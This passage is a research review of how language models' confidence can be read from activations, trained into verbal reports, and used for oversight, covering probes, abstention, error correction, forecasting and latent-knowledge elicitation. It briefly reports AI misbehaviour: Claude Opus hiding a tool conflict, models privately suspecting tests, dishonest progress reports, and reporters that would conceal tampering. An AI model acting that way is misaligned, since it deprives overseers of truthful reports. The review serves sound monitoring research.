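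Probe-SD also had the advantage of starting from the base model. When it started from the same reasoning model as ConfTuner, its out-of-domain ECE was 0.135 and its AUROC 0.774, and ConfTuner did at least as well on both. But ConfTuner's lead in AUROC comes almost entirely from SimpleQA (0.769 against 0.671), where the model gets very few questions right, and Xi and colleagues trained ConfTuner only once. Probe-SD kept a small lead on TriviaQA itself. The two methods seem about equally good at producing a useful final confidence number.

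However, when ConfTuner mentions a confidence in its reasoning, its final number often contradicts it. About 22% of its responses mention one, and in 28.0% of those the final number differs by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for Probe-SD, which changes both numbers together. In a typical case, the model reasons that its confidence is maybe around 60% and then states 20%. These contradictions affect about 6% of all ConfTuner's responses. They would mislead someone who reads the reasoning to understand the final number, though that number may still be the better estimate. Li and colleagues designed ConfTuner for models that answer without reasoning, so its training does not address the earlier number.

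Before settling on Probe-SD, Xi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward like that of RLCR, and it failed. In the longest run, of 437 steps, Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 91 and 93%, while its accuracy mostly varied between 69 and 81%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives a likely reason why. This kind of training can reward only the confidences a model already writes, so if a model never writes 30%, it can't be rewarded for doing so, even when 30% would earn more. The paper's solution is to fine-tune the model on a suitable range of confidences first. The failure is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because Xi and colleagues did little tuning and the approach had worked for Damani and colleagues with another model.

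### How the three methods compare

The numbers in this table come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The Probe-SD figures are for Qwen3-14B with question-level labels, except on MATH-500, where each response had its own label.

| | Steering (Miao and Ungar) | Probe-targeted fine-tuning (Cacioli) | Probe-SD (Xi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed to set up | Activations | Activations and weights | Activations and weights |
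| Access needed in use | Activations, for every question | Text, or token probabilities for the better signal | Text |
| Main cost | A separate run with 50 samples per question | One small weight update | 300,000 sampled responses and one full fine-tuning |
| Calibration (ECE) | 0.033 to 0.107 on MATH | 0.042 after Platt scaling | 0.012 on TriviaQA |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Not reported | 0.77 to 0.84 for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.930 on TriviaQA |
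| Transfer to new data | The vector moves confidence on other datasets, but its calibration there is untested | AUROC of 0.757 and 0.834 on two factual datasets | ECE of 0.099 and AUROC of 0.785 on three factual datasets; AUROC of 0.872 on MATH-500 |

The two training methods suit a developer that sells access to a model only through text. The developer could fit the probe and train the model privately, and its customers would get the model's improved confidence reports without seeing activations. An outside group couldn't do this for a closed model. Someone who already has the activations can use the probe directly, and on familiar questions it works about as well as the trained report.

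### The student keeps the probe's blind spots

A model trained on a probe's scores also learns the probe's mistakes. The probe's scores averaged 0.71 on the multiple-choice training questions that Qwen3-14B never answered correctly, so Probe-SD taught the model to state about 71% confidence in wrong answers. On new questions where the trained model chose the same wrong option in all four option orders, its stated confidence averaged 69%, but it was right only 6% of the time. The original model's stated confidence on such questions was 89%, so the training helped, but the trained model was still far too confident.

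Better labels may not solve this. Observed accuracy correctly labels those same training questions close to 0%, but the model trained on it still stated 65% confidence for its own consistent mistakes on new questions. The limit therefore seems to lie partly in the model's ability to detect its own errors, and not only in the probe's labels.

The trained model is also about as poor as the probe at choosing among its own answers. Xi and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each TriviaQA question. Keeping the answer with the highest stated confidence gave 77.8% accuracy, slightly below the 78.6% from taking the most common answer. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave 79.1%. Picking a correct answer whenever the sample contained one would have given 87.2%.

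## Can a model act on confidence it does not state?

A model can act on confidence it does not state, at least when it declines a question or changes an answer. In Gemma 3 27B, activations predict both behaviors better than the model's stated confidence and token probabilities do. But the model acts mostly on its own judgment of an answer, which is often wrong. Conversely, some models state informative confidence but don't reliably work harder on the problems they are unsure about until an outside program makes them try again.

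A model can hold information in its activations, use it, and report it, and different experiments test for each. If a probe predicts something on new questions, the activations contain information about it. If changing the activations changes the model's behavior, the model probably uses the information in them. Researchers test whether the model reports the information by comparing its statements with the facts. A model can't use or report information it doesn't have, but it can have information without doing either, and it can do one without the other.

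### Declining to answer

Abstaining, or declining to answer, is a good test because a model can do it without saying anything about its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four answer options. The experiment had four phases:

1. Each model had to pick an answer. The researchers recorded its stated confidence and its calibrated confidence, which is the probability it gave to the chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on separate questions.
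2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers repeated phase 2 with Gemma on 500 questions while steering its activations.
4. The prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

The confidence from phase 1 is the useful one, because the chance to abstain can't have influenced it.

In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and it abstained more often when its phase 1 confidence was low. A 10-point drop in calibrated confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This was roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search found relevant text on Wikipedia.

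However, GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to decline. It got 69.1% of the questions it still answered right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers than in phase 1, but also 337 fewer right ones. The prompt may have contributed, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them had one.

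Phase 4 tested whether the models could follow an explicit rule. For GPT-4o, the fitted relationship is roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.8\,c - 97.6$$

where $c$ is the calibrated confidence from phase 1, in percent, and $T_{50}$ is the threshold at which the model abstains half the time. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = c$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's $T_{50}$ was about 46%, so it was much too cautious. The figure was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. All four models combined their confidence with the instructed threshold, but only DeepSeek came close to the rule. Gemma also hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

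### Does confidence cause the abstaining?

In Phase 3, the researchers tested whether confidence causally affects Gemma's decision to abstain. They built a steering vector by contrasting 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 on which the preference was weak, then added or subtracted the vector at the last token before the answer. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

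Something at that token clearly controls abstaining, but it is less clear that it is confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the vector may represent a readiness to answer as well as confidence in the answer. A vector built from phase 1, where Gemma couldn't abstain, would have been a cleaner test.

The paper also estimates that 67% of the steering effect came from moving probability from the abstain option to the real answers. This estimate adds little, because Gemma always picked the most probable option. If steering makes it abstain less often, the probability of abstaining must have fallen relative to the other options.

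*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found a similar link between confidence and behavior without asking models to describe their confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or hand it over. For most of the models tested, earlier uncertainty about a question predicted this choice, even after controlling for surface features of the question. This evidence is correlational, but it extends the result to another kind of decision.

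### Two partial readings of the activations

The abstention study also fitted probes to Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer in phase 1. They explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence. Probes at the end of the question, before the answer options, explained none of the variance in either, so the signal depends on the options. The paper concludes that both kinds of confidence capture only part of the information in the same internal state.

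The 58% is unsurprising, because the model computes the option probabilities from the activation at this token. The 39% is more interesting, because Gemma stated its confidence in a separate run, after seeing which option it had picked. But neither figure shows that the two kinds of confidence share a single underlying state. An activation in Gemma 3 27B holds 5,376 numbers, easily enough for two separate signals, and the correlation between the two kinds of confidence was only 0.37.

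A correctness probe on these activations was no better than calibrated confidence at finding errors, with an AUROC of at most 0.59 compared with 0.62. The probe's score also didn't help predict abstention, since the part of it that the two kinds of confidence could not explain predicted abstention at chance (0.51).

The activations as a whole, however, predicted abstention well beyond what both kinds of confidence could explain. The remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.77, which fell only to 0.75 after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of all four options. So Gemma's activations contain a signal that predicts whether it will decline a question and that isn't fully captured by its stated confidence or output probabilities. Nobody knows what the signal represents, but it doesn't seem to be extra knowledge of which answers are right. This fits Kumaran's finding that confidence tracks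 commitment to an answer more than correctness.

### Finding and correcting its own errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer again and had it judge whether the answer was correct by writing "Y" or "N". Finally, they showed it that verdict and had it answer a second time.

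Gemma wrote "Y" for 98% of its right answers, but also for 68% of its wrong ones. When it wrote "N" for a wrong answer, it nearly always changed the answer. About a third of the wrong answers it changed became right, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The probes read activations at the line break just after the answer, before the request for a verdict. Earlier experiments had found stored confidence there. The table shows AUROC for predicting what Gemma did next.

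| What the score predicts | Token probability | Stated confidence | Visible signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Y" or "N", all answers | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| "Y" or "N", wrong answers only | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the new answer is right | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The visible signals in the first row include whether the answer was right. In the last two rows, they include how strongly the model favored "Y" over "N".

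The second row is the most striking. Among wrong answers, token probability barely predicts which ones Gemma will catch, while the probe predicts this very well. Another analysis in the paper gives the probe 0.892 instead of 0.958, which is still much higher than the visible signals score. Gemma's verdict on its answer therefore seems to be largely settled before anyone asks for it.

But these probes predict Gemma's verdict rather than correctness. Their score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly the model favored "Y", and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. So their AUROC of 0.986 can't be compared with the figures for probes that predict correctness.

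Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the probes were picking up surface features. A classifier fitted to the words and lengths of the question and answer reached only 0.564 for the verdict and for changed answers, and adding these features to the visible signals didn't help. That rules out simple cues such as answer length, but not everything a capable reader could infer from the text. Ashuach and colleagues' method, in which a second model reads the same text, would be a stricter control.

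The weakest claim is that Gemma's activations reveal which errors it can fix. The probe's 0.614 comes from 856 answers, and the text features alone reached 0.585, though perhaps not on the same answers. In a variant where Gemma judged wrong answers written by another model, the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly itself, so the probe could do well by recognizing questions Gemma could answer.

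### Changing the activations after the answer

The patching experiments show that Gemma can use the signal at the line break. The experiments measured error detection with $d'$, where zero means no detection. Hiding the answer lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 30 alone raised it to 0.89.

Erasing the line-break activation without hiding the answer had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same signal. In some middle layers, erasing both lowered $d'$ more than erasing the last token alone. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.31 with both erased and 0.82 with only the last token erased.

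A probe could also predict the verdict from the token right after the line break, but restoring the activation there had no effect, much as in the earlier experiments on stated confidence. The model therefore doesn't use the information at that position.

Gemma also sometimes acted against its own verdict, changing 27% of the wrong answers it had just marked "Y". The line-break probe predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the visible signals. This looks like doubt that affects the second answer without showing up in the verdict. The evidence isn't conclusive, because being asked again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong, and the patching experiments tested only the verdict.

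### Confidence that a model states but doesn't use

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after solving each of 100 problems. Accuracy generally rose with stated confidence, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low, and several open models reasoned for longer when it was high.

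The paper's title is a little too strong, because Anthropic's models often did reason less on problems where they were confident. Reasoning length is also a crude measure of effort. Still, stating low confidence did not reliably lead a model to check its work or start again.

Cao and colleagues therefore built a harness, which is an outside program that controls how a model runs. They used it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine whose confidence met all their standards for discrimination and calibration. The model's weights stay the same, and the harness follows these rules:

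1. Before solving, the model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to know the answer. It may not do any calculation yet.
2. The model solves the problem, then gives a second score and a reason for it.
3. A small classifier, fitted beforehand on 100 marked problems, uses the two scores to decide whether to stop or try again.
4. If the model tries again, it sees its earlier answers, scores and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning. The prompt tells it to use a different method.
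5. If there are several attempts, a separate run reads their reasoning and answers in random order and picks one. It doesn't see the confidence scores and may not write a new answer.

Rule 5 hides the scores because they hardly differ between attempts at the same problem. Their typical spread was 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 across problems. Xi and colleagues' probe and trained reports had the same weakness.

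Across 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, the harness raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It made 2.4 attempts per question on average, and the cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four independent attempts at every question and having a model choose among them gave 53.7% accuracy and cost $1.42 per question. The harness's gains came from problems where the model's first attempt had low or medium confidence. On problems where the first attempt had high confidence, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%.

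It is less certain that the confidence scores produced the gain. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the harness got 47.0% right, random retrying with the same average number of attempts got 45.7%, and a single attempt got 44.0%. The 95% interval for the harness ran from 37 to 57%, so the test could not detect a modest benefit from choosing the right problems to retry. Extra attempts and a good way of choosing among them may explain much of the improvement.

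### When a probe finds what the model seems to ignore

Similar claims come from studies of tool use, in which a model decides whether to call a calculator or a search engine. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. The probes read the activation before the reply began and reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. By default, the models still called tools on many easy tasks.

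Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the first sentence of the reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Prompts that discouraged tool use also suppressed necessary calls.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. By this standard, four models either called a tool they didn't need or didn't call one they needed on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the problems it always solved without one, while Llama 3.2 3B didn't call it on 75% of the problems where it needed one.

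Cheng and colleagues attribute most of these errors to a gap between recognizing the need for a tool and acting on it. However, they measure recognition with a probe that they fitted to the model's successes and failures. The probe shows what a researcher can work out from the activations, which may only be that a problem contains long numbers. It doesn't show that the model reached the same conclusion and then ignored it. Calling a calculator unnecessarily is also sensible if the extra call does no harm and might prevent a mistake.

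In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to judge reasoning models' intermediate answers and stop the reasoning once an answer looked right. This saved 24% of the tokens without hurting performance, which shows that the activations hold information that could shorten the reasoning. As with the tool probes, though, an outside program acts on the information. Showing that the model itself can use it would take an intervention on the activations, like the one at Gemma's line break.

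## Must self-knowledge be put into words to be useful for oversight?

An overseer who can read a model's activations doesn't need the model to put its confidence into words. A program can read a probe's score at any point in a response and act on it, as in the experiments on tool use. Verbal reports are more useful to people who see only text, and to anyone with a question that existing probes don't cover. Both methods have trouble with questions whose answers people can't grade. A model that has learned to repeat a probe's scores is also a weak check on that probe, because the two tend to make the same mistakes.

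### Reading a forecaster's activations

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for reading activations directly. It studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further to forecast real events. The model answers questions such as where a court hearing will take place, usually with several news articles in the prompt. It reasons in text, gives an answer and states the probability that the answer is right. Its answers were right about 37% of the time, while the probabilities it stated averaged about 50%.

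Instead of reading one activation, their main probe combines the activations of all the tokens in the prompt and the reasoning:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top (XR)$$

Here $X$ has one row for each of the $N$ tokens, and the trained matrices $L$ and $R$ each reduce an activation to 64 numbers. The result is a 64-by-64 table in which each entry is the product of one number from each set, averaged over all tokens. A linear formula then turns the table into a score. The probe can therefore respond to two features tending to occur at the same tokens, a pattern that a plain average of the activations would miss.

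Sarfati and colleagues also fitted probes to two general-purpose models that had no special training in forecasting.

| Model | AUROC: stated | probe | ECE: stated | probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the forecaster, the probe and the stated probability ranked answers equally well, differing only in calibration. The stated probabilities were about right below 50% and too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time.

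The paper concludes that the model's overconfidence is a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. For the forecaster, this is true only of the scale of its stated probabilities, because they already rank questions as well as the probe does. Rescaling them on questions with known outcomes might have closed much of the calibration gap, as it did for Qwen3-14B on trivia. The probe was still better calibrated on questions from two other news sources, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera stories.

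The GLM models' stated probabilities also ranked answers worse than their probes did. Some of the probes' advantage may come from answers the models had already drafted in their reasoning, which the probes could detect. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases for GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.055, which could be due to chance. A similar check on GLM-4.5-Air left a clear advantage of 0.110.

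A probe can also give a reading before the model starts to reason. At the end of the prompt, probes on the forecaster reached an AUROC of about 0.76. An overseer can use readings taken before the answer to identify risky questions, but not to determine which answers are wrong. Probing adds almost no computation, since a linear probe on Qwen3-14B needs 5,120 multiplications per reading, while the model does roughly 14 billion per token. Asking the model to state its confidence at every step would interrupt its work and might change it.

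### Evidence that the reasoning leaves out

Overseers may also want to know what a forecast is based on. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time and compared the forecaster's new responses with its original ones, using three responses to each prompt. In 460 of 1,303 comparisons, the average stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated responses to the same prompt.

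In the 107 silent cases, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues therefore call the probe a lie detector, but that overstates how useful it is here. To get this result, an overseer has to run the model with and without the article, and can then see the stated probability change without any probe. The probe also doesn't identify the article. Some of the 107 cases may be due to chance, because the average of three responses can shift by 5 points even when the article had no influence.

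A second experiment added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts. The model followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Its written reasoning was therefore a good guide to this kind of influence, and it explained changes in the forecast that the probe could only detect.

### Deciding which questions need reasoning

The same study used information the model had not stated to decide how much the model should reason. In these experiments, the researchers gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer at once. This forced answer matched its usual answer on 67% of the test questions. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

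They then took the eight most probable forced answers, rescaled their probabilities to total 1, and measured how spread out they were:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If the model gives one answer 90% probability and another 10%, $H$ is 0.33. If all eight answers are equally likely, $H$ is 2.08. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the questions into three equal groups by $H$.

| Spread of the forced answers | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy after reasoning |
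|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

A small classifier used the spread and a few related numbers to choose between answering at once and reasoning first. It cut generated tokens by 30 to 47% while keeping accuracy within about one percentage point of always reasoning. A version that used stated confidence helped little, apparently because stated confidence reflects how hard a question is rather than whether reasoning would change the answer. High-spread questions may need more evidence rather than more reasoning, but the study didn't test sending them to a search engine.

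This supports the view that information can be useful without being put into words. But the classifier uses output probabilities, not activations, so the result isn't evidence for probes in particular. Anyone who can see token probabilities and write the start of the model's reply could do the same.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

These experiments are small cases of a problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Suppose a model predicts what security cameras will show, and another program uses its predictions to choose actions with good-looking results. Some actions might tamper with the cameras. The predictions would still look good, even though the model might represent internally that the cameras no longer showed what was really happening. The problem is how to train the model to report this.

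One approach is to train a reporter, which reads the model's internal state and answers questions about what is happening. People grade the answers they can check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of reporter that this training could produce. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, such as camera footage. As long as the cameras work, both give the same answers and get the same grades. They differ only after tampering, when the human simulator reports that everything is fine.

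Reading the internal state doesn't remove this ambiguity. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes, since a human simulator seems not to need that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among outcomes that fit the visible evidence. Its answers would then vary with the activations without reporting what they represent.

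In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize part of the problem. They call a variable latent if the developers can't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback and the model's behavior is certain to produce an honest model, even if all feedback during training is correct.

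Their running example, a model that answers questions about the weather, shows why. Suppose the developers check its answers about wind against a gauge. While the gauge works, a model that reports its best estimate of the wind and a model that predicts the gauge reading both get full marks, so the feedback can't favor the first over the second. If the gauge later jams at zero, the first model may say it is windy, while the second will say it is calm.

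The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest model, but training might still do so most of the time. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that choose between models by looking inside them. An ordinary correctness probe isn't clearly such a method, because people fit it to marks. If a marker makes systematic errors, the probe can fit the marks better by learning those errors too.

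### What words can add

Most people who depend on a model see only its text, but a company that runs a probe can show them the result by printing a score such as "70%" next to each answer. This weakens the simplest argument for verbal reports, which is that users can read them. An outside auditor can compare the printed scores with answers marked right or wrong, as with a confidence the model states. In both cases the auditor needs the company to supply the numbers honestly, but doesn't need the activations.

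A stronger argument for putting self-knowledge into words is that a model can then answer follow-up questions that nobody had planned. A correctness probe measures only what its builder chose in advance. It can give a program a score of 0.3, but the score doesn't show whether the trouble is a missing figure, an ambiguous instruction or a doubtful step. If a model reports that it assumed the figures were in dollars, a person can check the document, which may be more useful than a better estimate of the chance of error.

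This generality is useful only if the answers are reliable, and most training has taught models to report only a single number. A model can learn to give a calibrated percentage without learning to give the real reason for its doubt. In its reasoning, the forecaster nearly always named the misleading article that had changed its forecast, but the reasoning often stayed the same when a real article was removed.

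### Reports need a teacher too

Probes also need answers marked right or wrong, which are scarce where oversight is hardest. Forecasts are unusually easy to mark because events eventually show whether they were right. Nobody can quickly mark several thousand long research plans or find every subtle flaw in a large program. Verbal reports seem to have an advantage here because a person can ask a model for its confidence without marking anything.

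Good reports lose most of this advantage, because the methods that most improve the model's untrained confidence estimates use either answers marked right or wrong or a probe fitted to such answers. Training on how often the model repeats an answer needs no marking, but it teaches the model to be confident in mistakes it makes consistently. A trained report, like a probe, therefore has to generalize from questions people can mark to questions they can't.

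Reports may still transfer better than probes. In the main comparisons with simple probes, reports trained on correctness kept more of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on new datasets. But researchers could mark the answers in those datasets, so the comparisons didn't test either method on questions too hard for people to mark. If people reward reports that seem right to them, a model could learn to predict their approval, as the theorem allows.

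Some methods try to avoid marks or to use them differently. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Burns and colleagues found directions in activations that track truth without using labels. The paper's own method trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. After training, the model is supposed to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This still relies on the model generalizing beyond any evaluator used in training.

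### Putting activations into words

Another option is to translate activations into words without asking the model for a report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study:

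1. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nobody has to label what any activation means, but nothing in the formula requires readable text either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first taught the pair to work with summaries written by another Claude model. Without this start, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

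In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influence inside the model supported this. A probe could have signalled a problem only if someone had thought to build one for that purpose. The descriptions gave the researchers an explanation to test.

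They used the same method to look for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested. For each response, they generated descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens and had another model check them for mentions of a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned a test for more than 5% of responses. On 7 of those 10, Opus's own text never mentioned one. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic mostly reduced the signs of suspicion, which suggests that the descriptions reflect something real.

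Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for not simply asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test. When asked, the model can reread everything and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached before. Asking also relies on the model to answer honestly, while the verbalizer learns only to describe the activation well enough that it can be rebuilt from the description.

However, the verbalizer is a full language model, so its descriptions often include made-up details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur at neighboring tokens. On a test in which Opus could resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than its own text did, partly because the 50 tokens covered so little of each long response.

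These tools also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing one layer's activations across a 200-token response takes about 100,000 tokens. That is practical for investigating a few puzzling responses, but a probe is much better for monitoring millions. A probe's scores can also be calibrated, whereas the share of descriptions that mention a test is not a probability.

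### What a model can put into words

Some of what a model computes may never be available for a report. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tried to separate the part of an activation that a model can talk about from the rest. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activation affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones:

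$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and the average covers many tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual final step gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

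They then split each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors for various concepts into a part made of such word vectors and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. In one test, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping in the word part of another item's vector put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping in the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

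The model can use information without going through the representation it reports from. In another experiment, researchers swapped the model's vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The model was evidently tracking the language in a form that the swap didn't change and that its report didn't reflect.

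A question can also bring information into the reportable part. Line lengths appeared in the word lists when the model was asked how long the lines were, but not when it only had to continue a passage with lines of the right length. So a model may still be able to access information it hasn't stated, and asking may change what it represents.

Researchers could apply this to self-assessment by splitting the direction of a correctness probe into the same two parts. If the signal lies mostly in the remainder, that would help explain why untrained reports miss it, and training might work by moving it into the word part. If the signal already lies in the word part, untrained reports must miss it because the model doesn't use it when choosing a number.

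The study also found that training a model to reflect in words can change how it behaves when it isn't asked to reflect. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 at random points in its tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. The training covered only these reflections, and the researchers never asked for them in the tests that followed. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after the transcript showed it inventing a software bug. In the other, its instructions contained a hidden order to mislead the user. The table shows average dishonesty, from 0 to 1.

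| Test | Original model | After reflection training | Trained model without the ethics-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to mislead | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The last column shows results with the vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth" removed from the model as it runs. On the first test, this undid almost all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. On the second, it undid about half of the improvement but also made the original model worse (0.48), so those vectors already had some effect on performance before the training.

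This result gives a different reason to teach a model to put its self-knowledge into words. If a model learns to say "I'm unsure about this figure" when asked, the concept of uncertainty might also become active when nobody asks, and lead the model to check the figure. This is a guess, because the experiment concerned honesty, not uncertainty. The result is also a warning to anyone who uses probes, because training only the model's words can change the activations that a probe reads.

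### The probe as an independent check

A signal can stop being informative once training optimizes against it. Methods that train a report on a probe, such as Probe-SD and probe-targeted fine-tuning, are milder because they copy the original model's probe scores into its text, which doesn't directly reward the model for changing how its answers score. But they can still weaken the probe as a check in two ways.

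A probe fitted before a model is trained to state its internal confidence may no longer work afterwards, because training can shift the model's activations while leaving the same information in them. Sarfati and colleagues end by asking whether such training would sharpen or degrade the signal that probes use, and their mathematics experiment offers some evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, a method that uses separate training signals for the reasoning and the stated confidence, and fitted a new probe. On competition problems outside the probe's training data, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a probe on the model without DCPO training.

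So training a report doesn't have to destroy the signal. But DCPO doesn't use a probe as the teacher, the two models' answers differed, and some of the problems used to fit the probe may have been in the model's training data. The result also doesn't show whether the first model's probe would have worked on the second.

The other weakness remains even if the probe still fits. The report inherits many of the probe's errors, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and the probe and the report each flag 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The table shows what share of answers would be wrong, given the flags, if the probe's and the report's errors were independent and if the report copied the probe.

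| Flags | Share wrong, independent errors | Share wrong, report copies probe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| One of the two | 37% | – |
| Both | 92% | 64% |

When the report is a copy of the probe, the second column matches the results of the probe alone. An overseer who treated the two as independent would think that an answer with no flags had a 2.7% risk of error, when the risk was nearly three times as high. Real reports fall between a copy and full independence. Even a report trained directly on correctness isn't fully independent of the probe, because both methods tend to miss confident misconceptions.

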